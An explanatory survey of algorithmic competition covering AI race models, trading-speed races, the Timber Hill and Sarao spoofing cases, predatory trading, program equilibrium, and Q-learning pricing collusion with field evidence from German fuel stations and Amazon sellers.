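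Fudenberg and Koh reach a similar result in a much more detailed model, in which two firms adjust their speed continuously while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Both firms face a risk of disaster whenever the better AI is ahead of safety research. If the risk is low, they race. If it is high, only holding back is stable. In between, either can happen, and public appeals could help by changing what each firm expects of the other. However, the firms in the model agree on how dangerous AI is, unlike real companies and governments.

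Formal models differ on whether openness helps. Armstrong and his co-authors found that teams take more risks when they know more about each other's capabilities. Fudenberg and Koh found that firms find it harder to hold back when each can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival notices. Teams in the older model choose their safety level only once, so knowing that a rival is close behind only leads them to cut it. Companies that make decisions every month can also respond to what they see, so the newer result is a better guide for them.

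In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) dispute that states racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, are in a prisoner's dilemma. They argue that governments overestimate the benefits of winning, and that racing makes the other side more likely to race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race between the United States and China would encourage secrecy and make it harder for them to work together on safety. Economists could measure the trading prize in pounds, but the payoffs in a race between states are guesses, and whether racing is the best choice depends on those guesses.

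### Does a lead last?

A lead in trading speed makes money immediately but disappears quickly. In 2010 Spread Networks finished a fibre-optic cable between Chicago and New York that cost about $300 million and cut the round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13. Within a few years, microwave links had cut it to under 9. The same few firms still won most of the races in London, but they had to keep spending to do so.

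An AI lead might last longer if AI speeds up AI research. Gan assumes that the most advanced systems in his model make research ten times as productive as the earliest ones. Even so, a company with a year's lead over two equal rivals has only a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with 33% when all three are level. The 55% figure comes from how he fitted the model, not from evidence about AI markets. If customers switch easily and rivals catch up within months, being first is worth less, so companies have less reason to take risks to get there.

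One company's lead could also make its rivals more reckless. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a game in which an unsafe option offered faster progress, and those who were behind chose it more often. Players also took their opponent's last move into account. They had far less at stake than a company or a country would, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But the result suggests that a leader who slows down to be careful should also worry about what the others are doing to catch up.

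## What happens when rivals can predict each other's algorithms?

A fast trading program can lose money to a slower rival who can predict its trades. Between November 2007 and March 2008, two Norwegian day traders, Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby, profited in this way from Timber Hill, a firm that specialised in automated trading. They did not know each other, and each learned how the firm's program responded by trading with it. "After acting against it a few times, you see how it behaves," Larsen told a newspaper, according to Information Age.

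### How the two traders moved Timber Hill's prices

The program was a market maker in several thinly traded shares on the Oslo exchange. When someone bought from it, it raised both its buying and selling prices. That makes sense after a large purchase, because the buyer may know something the market maker doesn't. But according to the Norwegian Supreme Court's judgment in the case, *HR-2012-00919-A* (2012), the program did this however few shares the buyer took.

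Suppose the program buys at 99 kroner, sells at 100, and moves both prices by 1 krone after each trade. A trader buys 1,000 shares at 100 kroner, then 10 at 101, 10 at 102 and 10 at 103. The program will now buy at 103, so the trader sells it 1,000 shares at that price. The program then lowers its prices by 1 krone, and the trader sells it the other 30 at 102. The shares cost 103,060 kroner and bring in 106,060, a profit of 3,000. The trader breaks even on the 30 extra shares and buys them only to move the price.

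Larsen and Veiby had to finish each cycle within a few minutes, before anyone else's orders interfered. They also ran it in reverse, selling first and buying back at a lower price. One of them made 243,000 kroner before brokerage fees in 42 such episodes, and the other made about 156,000 in 30. Their trading repeatedly set off the exchange's automatic alarms, and on 14 March 2008 the exchange paused trading in one of the shares.

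In October 2010 an Oslo court convicted both men of market manipulation. It gave them suspended prison sentences of 120 and 90 days and confiscated 165,000 and 105,000 kroner. An appeal court acquitted them a year later, and in May 2012 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal by three votes to two.

All five judges agreed that the trades met the legal definition of manipulation, because they gave misleading signals about demand and created artificial prices. It did not matter that those prices were brief. The judges cited an EU ruling about a trader who pushed a share down to €73 for one second, bought 4,350 shares, and could sell them minutes later for nearly 10% more.

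The judges disagreed about whether the law was meant to punish what Larsen and Veiby did. Judge Webster, for the majority, noted that the two men were small traders who had acted openly and done little harm to the market, and that Timber Hill had since stopped adjusting its prices in this way. She also thought a firm might sensibly accept some losses to people who learn how its program responds, if a better program would cost more. She was uneasy about using criminal law to stop other investors from adapting to a program, though she reached her conclusion with some doubt.

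Judge Tønder, dissenting, answered that a human trader would soon have noticed the losses and stopped. The program carried on until the people responsible for it noticed, so the two men could show the whole market false prices for months. He was probably right about this difference between programs and people. As with the two booksellers on Amazon, how long the episode lasted depended on how closely an owner was watching. *Robotsaken* (Knudsen, 2012), a set of slides by the prosecutor who lost the case, suggests that the ruling did not give people a general licence to manipulate prices whenever their counterparty is a robot.

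### Fake orders for programs that read the order book

Unlike Larsen and Veiby, who bought the shares they ordered, a spoofer places orders to mislead traders who look at the order book, then cancels them before anyone can accept them. Many trading programs predict that the price will fall when the quantity for sale exceeds the quantity that buyers want. If a book holds 10,000 contracts on each side and a spoofer adds fake offers to sell 3,600 more, the sell side's share rises from 50% to 58%. Programs that react by selling push the price down. The spoofer then buys at the lower price and cancels the fake offers.

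Navinder Sarao, the London trader whom US authorities charged over the Flash Crash, automated this in the E-mini market. He admitted all the findings in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Consent Order of Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2016), which settled the CFTC's case without a trial. One of his programs placed four to six very large sell orders, usually starting three or four ticks (the smallest possible price steps) above the best selling price. When the price moved, the program moved all the orders with it, on average within half a second, so that they stayed out of buyers' reach.

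Between 2010 and 2015 Sarao's program placed 19,888 of these fake orders, and buyers filled all or part of only 90. The price fell by slightly more than one tick on average while the program was running, enough to make his real trades at least 1.7 times as profitable per contract as when he had no fake orders in the book.

Another of Sarao's programs exploited an exchange rule. At each price, the exchange fills the oldest order first, but increasing an order moves it to the back of the queue. Whenever someone else's order of a certain size joined the queue behind Sarao's, the program added one contract to his order, which sent it to the back again. The order still looked like a real offer to anyone reading the order book.

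Sarao also had to avoid being predictable. In February 2009 he asked a programmer to make it easy to vary the size of his orders, because people who kept seeing the same size would notice what he was doing, "rendering my spoofing pointless". Later that week he complained that other traders kept filling his fake orders, which was costing him money.

On 6 May 2010 Sarao ran the first program continuously from 12:17 p.m. to 2:40 p.m. Eastern Time, and for about two hours its orders made up 20% to 29% of all offers to sell. The court found that he had contributed to an extreme imbalance in the order book. He switched the program off just as the steepest fall began, although he placed other fake orders until 2:45. He used the program 3,653 times over the years, and none of the other days had a crash like that one. His orders probably made the market more fragile that afternoon without being enough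 to cause the crash on their own. The settlement cost him more than $38 million, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016).

### Trading against someone who has to sell

A trader can also profit from knowing that a rival will be forced to act. *Predatory Trading* (Brunnermeier and Pedersen, 2005) models what happens when other traders learn that a large fund has to sell.

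Suppose a share trades at $80, and the price falls by $1 for every million shares that large traders sell to ordinary investors. A fund in trouble has to sell 10 million shares. If it sells alone, the price falls to $70 and the fund gets $75 a share on average. Suppose instead that another large trader, who also owns 10 million shares, sells at the same time and the same speed. The price falls to $60, and each of them gets $70 a share on average. The second trader then buys 10 million shares back while the price recovers to $70, paying $65 on average. It ends up with as many shares as before and $50 million more in cash, which is the amount its selling cost the fund.

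Brunnermeier and Pedersen call this predatory trading. It is most severe when there are few predators, since a larger number would compete to buy the shares back. They also show that a predator can push a solvent fund into trouble. A predator that knows a fund must sell once the price drops below $75 may profit by selling until the price gets there. Stop-loss orders and portfolio insurance also trigger selling when prices fall, and in 1987 other traders did sell ahead of the portfolio insurers.

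The evidence for predatory trading in real markets is mostly anecdotal, as Brunnermeier and Pedersen acknowledge. One of their examples is a Business Week article alleging that Goldman Sachs and other firms sold the same assets as Long-Term Capital Management when the hedge fund was failing in 1998.

### Why informed traders add noise

Investors who aren't in trouble also have reasons to hide their trading. Suppose a pension fund discovers that a company is worth more than its share price suggests and buys shares over several hours. If a fast trader detects the early purchases, it can infer what the fund knows and buy too, which makes the rest of the fund's purchases more expensive. Yang and Zhu (2020) call this back-running.

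In the model, an investor's first order is x = βf + z. Here f is how far the investor's private information says the value differs from the price, β is the number of shares the investor buys for each dollar of difference, and z is a random number that averages zero. If β is 50,000 and the investor thinks the share is worth $2 more than its price, it would buy 100,000 shares if z were zero. Back-runners who saw that order and knew β could work out the $2 exactly. If z is typically about 50,000 shares in either direction, they can infer from an order for 100,000 only that f is probably between $1 and $3. Adding z protects the investor's information but makes it buy more or fewer shares than it would like.

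Adding noise to an order is profitable for an investor if the back-runners' information about the order is accurate enough. With ten back-runners, it is profitable unless the typical error in each one's information is about as large as the random trading by everyone else in the market. Yang and Zhu therefore expect noise to be common. They also found that when there are many back-runners, more accurate information can reduce the back-runners' profits, probably because investors respond by hiding more.

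Research on real orders supports parts of this. Yang and Zhu cite Sağlam's finding that large orders cost more to carry out when traders split them into pieces of regular size at regular intervals. In Sweden, van Kervel and Menkveld found that HFT firms at first trade against a large institution's order but switch to trading in the same direction if the order goes on long enough. These findings show that fast traders detect large orders. They don't show that institutions use as much noise as is optimal in the model, which has only two trading periods.

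### How much randomness to use

A small game shows how a trader should choose at random. Each day the trader must place a large order in one of two time windows. Window B costs 2 more than window A because fewer people trade then. A predator can watch only one window, and if it watches the one the trader uses, the trader loses 10 and the predator gains 10. The table shows the trader's cost.

| | Predator watches A | Predator watches B |
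|---|---|---|
| Trader uses A | 10 | 0 |
| Trader uses B | 2 | 12 |

A trader who always uses the cheaper window pays 10 every day once the predator has noticed. To do better, the trader has to make both windows equally profitable for the predator to watch. If the trader uses A with probability p, the predator gains 10p on average by watching A and 10(1 − p) by watching B, which are equal when p is one half.

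The predator also has to make both windows cost the trader the same on average. If it watches A with probability q, A costs 10q and B costs 2 + 10(1 − q). Both equal 6 when q is 0.6. So the trader picks each window half the time, the predator watches A 60% of the time, and the trader's average cost falls from 10 to 6.

The trader uses the more expensive window, B, as often as the cheaper one, A. If the trader used A 60% of the time instead, the predator would watch A every day and the trader's average cost would rise from 6 to 6.8. Of the 6 that the trader pays, 5 goes to the predator and 1 is the extra cost of using B on half the days.

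The trader could announce that they choose by coin toss and lose nothing, as long as each day's result stayed secret. But anyone who knew Timber Hill's rule could profit from it.

### The cost of being hard to read

A troubled fund that hides its need for money from predatory traders has to hide it from everyone else too. Brunnermeier and Pedersen point out that such a fund may be unable to solve the problem by borrowing, because asking for a loan reveals the need.

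Similarly, a government that keeps its military software secret makes it harder for an enemy to exploit, but also gives up a way to reassure that enemy. Altmann and Sauer point out that an autonomous weapon may look exactly like a remotely controlled one. A rival that can't tell them apart has to prepare for the more dangerous one.

Threats also need to be predictable to deter a rival. Suppose a state gains 3 by cheating on an agreement and loses 5 if its rival punishes it. If the rival punishes it 90% of the time when it cheats and 10% of the time when it doesn't, cheating raises its expected loss from punishment by 4, which is more than it gains. If the rival is more erratic and the figures are 60% and 40%, cheating raises the expected loss by only 1, so cheating is worthwhile. The punishments that can keep two sellers' prices high depend on the same difference between the two probabilities.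 In practice, that difference also depends on monitoring, which is easier between shops than between armies.

A state can keep military secrets and still deter enemies if it hides the right things. Britain says publicly that one of its nuclear-armed submarines is always on patrol, but keeps the submarine's position secret. An enemy therefore knows it could not prevent retaliation. The secret position serves the same purpose as the trader's secret coin toss.

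Britain is also deliberately vague about when it would use the missiles, so that a rival can't go right up to a known limit and stop there. An automatic defence with a fixed trigger would be open to this tactic if an enemy learned the trigger, just as Timber Hill's program was. The drawback is that a rival might cross a vague limit by mistake.

Thomas Schelling described a different use of uncertainty in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), which he called the threat that leaves something to chance. A nuclear power can't credibly threaten to start a war over a small dispute, because the war would destroy it too. But it can create some risk of a war that neither side chooses, for example by sending troops into a tense border area. If a rival stands to gain 5 from the dispute and lose 100 in a war, a risk of about 5% is enough to make it give way. The threat works only if the rival knows roughly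 how large the risk is, even though it can't know whether war will break out.

Military systems that sometimes escalate by themselves would create a risk of this kind, and a government might be tempted to use it as a threat. The threats Schelling described give the other side time to back down as the danger grows. A flash war would leave almost no time, so the threat could cause the war before the other side could back down.

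### Programs that read each other's code

Algorithms that can fully read each other can sometimes cooperate where they otherwise could not. Moshe Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) studies games in which each player submits a program that can read the other's program before it acts.

The two trading firms described earlier are each tempted to buy a $4 million connection, although they earn $5 million each if neither does and only $1 million each if both do. Suppose each firm submits a program with this rule: "If the other program is identical to this one, don't buy. Otherwise, buy." Neither program buys, and each firm earns $5 million. If one firm submits a different program, the other firm's program buys the connection, and the first firm earns at most $1 million. Neither firm gains by changing its program, even though they play only once and cannot retaliate later.

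The rule is fragile because a single extra space in one program would make both firms buy. Mihály Bárász and his co-authors later designed programs that cooperate when they can prove that the other program will cooperate with them, even if it is worded differently. This method works for short programs written in formal logic. Nobody can yet read the code of a large language model and prove how it will act.

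Each side must also be sure that the program it inspects is the one that will run. Two firms might give their programs to an exchange to run, but hostile states have no one they both trust to do this. A state that let a rival inspect its defence software would probably also reveal the software's flaws, which is a strong reason to refuse.

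## Can pricing algorithms learn to keep prices high without an agreement?

Rivals can also cooperate without reading each other's code if they compete repeatedly, as the two fuel stations across the road from each other do. Economists disagree about why simple learning programs reach high prices in simulations, and the reason affects how easily a rival could break the cooperation.

### Why repeated play can keep prices high

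Suppose two sellers of the same product charge the same high price and split a profit of 10 evenly each period. If one undercuts slightly, it takes all 10. The other then cuts its price to cost, and neither earns anything from then on. Whether undercutting pays depends on the discount factor, d, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a seller values next period's profit relative to this period's. If d is 0.9, a profit of 5 next period counts as 4.5 now, and a profit of 5 the period after that counts as 4.05.

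A seller that keeps its price high earns 5 + 5d + 5d² + … = 5 / (1 − d), where d is the discount factor. A seller that undercuts earns 10 once. Keeping the price high therefore pays if d is at least one half. If d is 0.9, cooperation is worth 50. If d is 0.4, it is worth only 8.3, so each seller would undercut.

Fast programs make the condition easier to meet, because an undercutter earns extra profit only until the rival responds. When the rival takes k periods to respond, keeping the price high pays only if dᵏ is at least one half. With a discount factor of 0.9, undercutting doesn't pay if the rival responds within six periods, but it does if the response takes seven. Cooperation is also harder with more sellers. When n sellers share the 10, d has to be at least 1 − 1/n, which is 0.75 for four sellers.

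The rival must also have reason to carry out its threat. In this example it does, because once one seller prices at cost, the other cannot make a profit by charging more or less. In what economists call a trigger strategy, a seller charges the high price until anyone undercuts it, and the competitive price from then on. Dilip Abreu later worked out shorter punishments, in which a seller that fails to punish a rival is punished too.

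The folk theorem shows that if players are patient enough, repeated play can sustain any outcome that gives each of them a higher payoff than the lowest the others could force on them. The theorem doesn't determine which outcome they will reach. Rivals who can't communicate still have to settle on a price and on how to respond if one of them departs from it, and some economists doubted that programs could do this.

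### How Q-learning works

Most of the research uses Q-learning, a trial-and-error method in which a program keeps a score for each action in each situation and updates it from results. For a pricing program, the action is a price and the situation is usually the set of prices that everyone charged in the last period. The score estimates the total discounted profit from charging that price now and the best-scoring prices afterwards. After each period the program changes one score:

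new score = (1 − a) × old score + a × (profit + d × best score in the new situation)

The learning rate, a, determines how much weight the latest result gets. Suppose a price has a score of 5, the learning rate is 0.15 and the discount factor is 0.95. The program charges that price and earns 0.30. If the best score in the situation that follows is 5.2, the price's score rises to 0.85 × 5 + 0.15 × (0.30 + 0.95 × 5.2), or about 5.04. If the rival responds with a price cut and the best score that follows is 4.5, the price's score falls to about 4.94. In this way a program can learn that a price cut that is profitable at first reduces later profits, without any instruction about rivals or retaliation.

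The program also has to try prices that look unprofitable, or it would never find out whether they are. Programmers usually make it choose every price at random at first, then do so less and less often. In an unchanging environment, Q-learning eventually finds the best policy under mild conditions. That guarantee doesn't hold when the rival is also learning, because the best policy keeps changing.

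### What two learning programs did

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, put two Q-learning programs in a simulated market. The programs sold similar but not identical products, so the one charging more lost many customers but not all. Each unit cost 1 to make. Sellers who cared only about the current period would both charge about 1.47, while a monopolist who owned both products would charge about 1.92 and earn 51% more.

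Each program could choose among 15 prices between 1.43 and 1.97. It saw both programs' prices from the previous period, which made 225 possible situations, and kept a score for each price in each situation, or 3,375 scores in all. It also saw its own profit, but it knew nothing about demand in advance and could not communicate with the other program.

Nearly every run settled into a stable pattern. Calvano and colleagues measured profit gain on a scale where 0% is the competitive profit and 100% is the monopoly profit. Across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and experimentation, the average gain was between 70% and 90%. In the combination they studied most closely, it was 85%, so each seller earned about 44% more than it would have under competition.

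To find out why neither program undercut the other, the researchers took pairs that had settled, forced one program to cut its price for a single period, and then let both continue on their own. In pairs that had settled at 1.78, the other program responded by cutting its price to about 1.54. Both prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of runs the forced cut was unprofitable once the losses from the temporary price war were included, and it typically cost the program that made it 3% to 4% of its discounted profit.

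Calvano and colleagues took this as evidence of collusion in the economist's strict sense, in which a threat of punishment keeps prices high. High prices alone would not have been enough evidence, because the computer scientists Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak had earlier found that Q-learning sellers held back output even when they had no memory and so could not punish anyone. In Calvano's market, programs without memory earned little more than the competitive profit. The table shows how the gain changed in other versions.

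| Version of the market | Profit gain |
|---|---|
| Two sellers, 15 prices, discount factor 0.95 | 85% |
| Three sellers | 64% |
| Four sellers | 56% |
| 100 possible prices | 70% |
| A rival that enters and leaves at random | below 60% |
| Discount factor 0.35 | 16% |

Most of the last figure may be an artefact, since the exact competitive price was not among the 15 prices and rounding it up would by itself produce a gain of about 12%. The results for three and four sellers are more surprising, because in early laboratory experiments people often colluded tacitly in pairs but rarely in threes and almost never in larger groups, though some later experiments found more tacit collusion.

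### Sellers that take turns

Calvano's programs set prices simultaneously, which real competitors seldom do. Klein (2018), in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, had two programs take turns setting prices. The programs sold identical products, so the cheaper one got every customer, and each saw only its rival's current price.

Klein counted a run as a collusive equilibrium if profits were above his competitive benchmark and neither program could have earned more against the rule the other had learned. When the programs had seven prices to choose from, 667 of 1,000 runs met this definition, 241 of them at the full monopoly price. When one program was forced to cut its price, prices kept falling, and the program that had cut first lost more than it had gained. After a few periods, one program raised its price back to the monopoly level.

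With 25 possible prices, almost no runs ended in an equilibrium. The programs undercut each other in small steps until one of them raised its price sharply and the cycle began again. Within a pair, the same program always made the costly jump, and the other profited from it. Average profits stayed above the competitive benchmark, but the programs no longer held a price steady through the threat of retaliation.

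### Hundreds of thousands of periods

Calvano's programs took about 850,000 periods to settle with typical settings, and several million when they experimented a lot. If sellers changed their prices once an hour, 850,000 periods would take 97 years. Even with a new price every minute, they would take more than a year and a half.

Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, argue that this slowness is built into the method. They studied a version with only two prices, competitive and monopoly. While a rival is still choosing mostly at random, it is as likely to undercut after cooperation as after a price war, so a program gains nothing by rewarding or punishing it. In their simulations, the most successful cooperative rule was to charge the monopoly price after both sellers had charged the same price, and the competitive price after they had charged different ones. This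 rule did not become stable until period 12,308. Even then, both programs had to happen to try the monopoly price at the same time, often enough for its score to overtake that of the competitive price.

Programs that stopped experimenting sooner learned to cooperate less often. The share of runs that ended with a cooperative rule fell from 46% to 16% when random experimentation faded ten times faster, and to 1% when it faded a hundred times faster. The published version of *Artificial Collusion*, by den Boer and his co-authors, concludes that Q-learning can learn collusive equilibria only on timescales that are irrelevant to a firm's objective.

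One reply is that profits start to rise long before the programs settle. Another is that firms could train their programs in a simulation first. Calvano and colleagues tested this by pairing settled programs with new partners. The profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, so most of what a program had learned was specific to its old partner. The new pairs then recovered much of the gain in less than a tenth of the original time, but that still means thousands of periods of trading at poor prices.

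The objection seems right about Q-learning but not about learning programs in general. Calvano and colleagues chose Q-learning, a slow method, because it has few settings and is easy to analyse. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) summarises earlier experiments in which pricing agents built on language models reached high prices within a few dozen periods.

### How much depends on the settings

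Whether prices rise at all can depend on the details of the learning rule. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes studied programs designed to maximize only current profit. When the programs updated their scores for every price after each period, by calculating what the prices they had not charged would have earned, they ended up at the competitive price. With the ordinary rule, which updates only the score of the price charged, prices stayed high because the programs did not evaluate the alternatives.

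Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, defending their own result in *Algorithmic Collusion*, answered that the difference lies in how programs experiment. They maintain that programs that experiment at random, as theirs did, learn real collusion, but they concede that other learning programs can reach high prices by mistake. The mathematical analysis in *Learning to Charge More* (2025) also allows for both. Q-learning sellers keep prices high without any punishment under one set of conditions and learn a trigger strategy under another.

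The number of available prices also matters. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, rebuilt Calvano's market and trained 1,024 pairs of programs for each number of prices. The programs ended up 64% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price when they had 15 prices to choose from, but only 24% of the way when they had 100. Under the same demand formula, these results correspond to profit gains of about 84% and 37%. Calvano and colleagues reported a profit gain of 70% with 100 prices. The two teams trained their programs differently, and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso stopped after two million periods whether or not the programs had settled, which may explain part of the gap between 37% and 70%.

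Firms choose their own software, so results from one set of settings are weak evidence of how common high prices would be in practice. Field evidence from German petrol stations and online shops is more direct.

### A threat or a failure to explore

Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin were among the first to suggest that the programs in such simulations may not experiment enough. A program that stops trying low prices too early will not find out that undercutting is profitable. Its price then stays high because of an error that neither seller has corrected.

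Martino Banchio and Giacomo Mantegazza describe how such errors can reinforce each other in programs that have no memory and so cannot retaliate. Suppose two programs have drifted to a low price. Both earn little, so each one's score for the low price falls until the high price scores better, and they move up at about the same time. Each program's estimates depend on what the other was doing. This link, which Banchio and Mantegazza call spontaneous coupling, can keep prices above the competitive level without a threat.

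For programs with memory, the dispute is over whether the temporary price war that follows a forced price cut is a punishment. Den Boer and colleagues showed that rules with no reward or punishment in them can produce the same pattern of prices. Epivent and Lambin found that a price war also followed when researchers forced a program to raise its price. A trigger strategy could in principle punish any departure from the collusive price, so that finding alone doesn't rule out punishment. But it would be odd to punish a rival for raising its price, since that sends you customers.

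Calvano and colleagues had anticipated part of this. After a small forced price cut, both programs lowered their prices further before recovering. Calvano and colleagues thought this made sense as a punishment, but not if the system was merely drifting back to its earlier prices. Their argument is weaker than it looks, because a program's table can specify any price in any situation, so prices can take any route back.

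Lopes de Moraes and De Losso checked how much of the recovery was a response to undercutting. In 914 of their 1,024 pairs, the two tables led back to the same prices, or the same cycle of prices, from all 225 situations, so prices would have recovered after any disturbance. Pairs of tables filled with random numbers also returned to their starting prices in 70% of trials, though they took almost three times as long.

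The programs did little better against a rival that punished undercutting. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso wrote a program that charged a high price until the other seller undercut it, then charged the competitive price from then on. Of the 2,048 trained programs, 77% undercut it within four periods and never regained its cooperation. When trained pairs swapped partners without further learning, their average price fell from 67% to 13% of the way to the monopoly price.

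### The test that separates the two

A threat works if no plan of price cuts would earn the rival more than keeping its price high. Researchers can check this exactly in a simulation by freezing one program's table, so that its response to every situation is known, and computing the rival's most profitable sequence of prices against it. If a plan of price cuts earns more, the rival kept its price high only because it had not found that plan.

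A single forced cut is a much weaker test, because the program goes straight back to its old rule afterwards. A better plan might choose different prices during the price war, wait for the rival to recover and then undercut it again. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso confirmed that the single cut loses money in 92% of their pairs. But the best plan against the frozen partner earned on average 17.5% more than the program was earning, and in all but one pair, at least one program could have earned more.

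This seems to contradict Calvano and colleagues, who found that about half of their runs ended in an equilibrium and that programs gave up only 0.2% of their profit on average. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the 0.2% figure covers only a single departure from the learned rule, after which the program follows that rule again. That reading is plausible, because Calvano and colleagues describe solving a system of linear equations. Linear equations are enough to value a fixed rule, but finding the best plan is not a linear problem, because it means choosing the best price in every situation. Training may also explain some of the difference. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained five pairs until they settled, as in the original study, the gain from the best plan shrank to 10.4%.

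*Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) does not accept that the threat is missing. It treats the programs' learned rules as an implicit version of Abreu's punishments and proposes to prevent collusion by dismantling them. But its evidence for this premise comes from Calvano's experiment, so it cannot settle what that experiment found.

Klein's results are better evidence that programs can learn a real threat. He used the stricter test, computing each program's best response to its rival's whole rule, and two thirds of his runs with seven prices passed. Those programs had only 49 scores to learn, and in 500,000 periods they could try every price in every situation many times. With 25 prices there were 625 scores, and almost no runs passed. Having few scores to learn is not sufficient, though, since about half of den Boer's runs in the two-price market ended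 with rules that were not an equilibrium.

In Calvano's larger market, the high prices are well established, and the threat behind them deters a seller that tries one price cut and then returns to its earlier pricing. But a seller that studied its rival's responses could do better by undercutting, much as the two Norwegian traders did with Timber Hill's program. Whether prices then stayed high would depend on how quickly the rival learned to respond.

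## Do pricing algorithms raise prices in real markets, and what can the law do?

Simulations of Q-learning don't show whether pricing algorithms cost shoppers money, because real sellers use other software and often face rivals who set prices by hand. Studies of real markets have found higher prices in some cases, but only some of the increases look like cooperation, in which each seller gives up immediate profit because of how its rival would respond.

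### Fuel stations in Germany

Since August 2013, German fuel stations have had to report every price change in real time to a public authority, which shares the data with apps and satellite navigation systems. The authorities were worried about tacit collusion and wanted to help drivers find the cheapest fuel, but the rule also gave each station free and almost perfect information about its rivals' prices.

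Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied these records from January 2016 to December 2018. Pricing software became widely available to German stations in 2017, but no public record shows who bought it. The researchers therefore looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, how large the changes were, and how fast it reacted to a rival. They classified a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures shifted within the same four weeks. About 30% of stations qualified, and most of the shifts came in mid-2017.

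Adopters may differ from other stations in ways that also affect profit, such as having better managers. To reduce this problem, Assad and colleagues predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. If a brand's head office subsidises the software, a station gets it for reasons unrelated to its town. The method would still mislead if head offices changed pricing policy in other ways at the same time.

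Across all adopters, the margin between the retail and wholesale price rose by about 9%. The effect depended heavily on who else had the software.

| Local market | Change in margin |
|---|---|
| One station, which adopts | No clear change |
| Two stations, one adopts | No change |
| Two stations, both adopt | 3.2 cents a litre, or 38% |

Where both stations adopted the software, prices rose by 4 cents a litre, or €2 for a 50-litre tank. Better demand forecasts can't easily explain this pattern, because they should also have helped stations with no local rival. The software seems to have weakened competition.

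Margins started to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted pricing programs. Assad and colleagues take this as a sign that the programs were learning to collude. If so, they learned much faster than the Q-learning programs in the laboratory, which would have needed years at any realistic rate of price changes. Software companies say they train their programs on past data first, which may explain the difference.

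Stations in these markets also became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut with an immediate cut of their own, but no more likely to follow a price rise. We would expect this pattern if stations were threatening to punish undercutting. The evidence is weaker than it seems because fast reactions were one of the signs used to identify adopters, though this doesn't explain why stations reacted differently to cuts and rises.

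The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. For markets where every station adopted, Assad and colleagues reported a 28% rise in margins in a 2020 version of their paper. Clark and Ershov (2023) gave almost 40% in a summary, using four signs of adoption that only about 20% of stations showed. The Marketing Science Institute (2024) gave 30% in its notice of a talk by Ershov. In the version published in 2024, Assad and colleagues still found that margins in markets of two or three stations rose only if all of them adopted.

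This is the best field evidence of tacit collusion between algorithms, but Assad and colleagues say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by the software companies or fuel brands. They also couldn't see whether neighbouring stations used the same software.

### Amazon sellers who invite others to raise prices

Many independent sellers on Amazon use repricing programs that keep their prices slightly below their rivals'. In *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, Leon Musolff found that sellers who started using these programs cut their prices by 17% and that market prices fell by 10%. Programs that undercut each other can push the price down until sellers make little money.

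Repricing companies responded with "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise the price to try to get other sellers to follow. Suppose two sellers pay $10 for a product. One program always charges a cent less than the other seller. The second does the same until the price reaches $12, then jumps back to $20. The first program follows it to $19.99, and the undercutting starts again. If the price falls steadily between jumps, it averages $16, whereas without the jumps it would end up near $10.

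Where a seller adopted such a strategy in a market with fewer than six serious competitors, market prices eventually rose by 11.4%. If prices first fell by 9.67% and then rose by 11.4%, they would end up almost where they started, so these figures do not show that repricing programs have made shoppers worse off overall. But Musolff's model implies that the average price over a cycle would be the monopoly price, and that prices could rise substantially if more sellers used today's tools. Such cycles were still rare in his data, even though every product he studied had at least one seller with a repricing tool.

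Fisher (2025), writing on the website of the American Antitrust Institute, an advocacy group, goes further and argues that the low prices from real pricing algorithms are short-lived and give way to higher ones. That fits the German stations and the resetting sellers, but is too strong as a general rule while resetting is rare. Knowledge at Wharton's *Why AI Pricing Doesn't Always Drive Prices Higher* describes another study of Amazon, which found that the effect of algorithms on prices depends on how much shoppers compare products.

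Resetting is at most half cooperation. The seller who jumps to $20 temporarily gives up sales to raise the price, but the seller who follows gives up nothing because it still undercuts the first.

### Unequal speed without collusion

Prices can also rise when no seller holds back from competing. Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, tracked the prices of allergy medicines at their five largest online retailers in the United States. Two retailers could change prices within an hour, one changed them daily, and two changed them only early on Sunday mornings. For the same products, the daily retailer charged 10% more than the fastest one, and the weekly retailers charged about 30% more.

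An example shows why a slow seller charges more. Two sellers each pay $5 for a product and share 200 customers, who will all buy from one or the other. Each seller gets 100 customers when their prices are equal, and loses 10 to the other for every dollar its price is higher. If both set prices at the same time, each charges $15 and earns $1,000.

Now suppose one seller sets its price for the week, and an hour later the other sets whatever price earns it the most. The fast seller's best price is $7.50 plus half the slow seller's price. The slow seller knows that if it raises its price by a dollar, its rival will raise its own by 50 cents, so it loses fewer customers than it would if the rival's price stayed the same. Its best price is now $20, and the fast seller charges $17.50. The slow seller earns $1,125 and the fast one $1,562.50. Only the customers lose, even though neither seller is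 punishing or rewarding the other.

Brown and MacKay fitted a model to their data and estimated that the retailers' pricing technology raised average prices by 5% and profits by 10%. These effects are simulated, and slow retailers may also charge more for other reasons, such as higher costs. The German results don't fit the theory well, because margins did not rise when only one of two stations adopted the software. Perhaps the gap in speed was small there, since stations without the software could also see their rivals' prices in real time.

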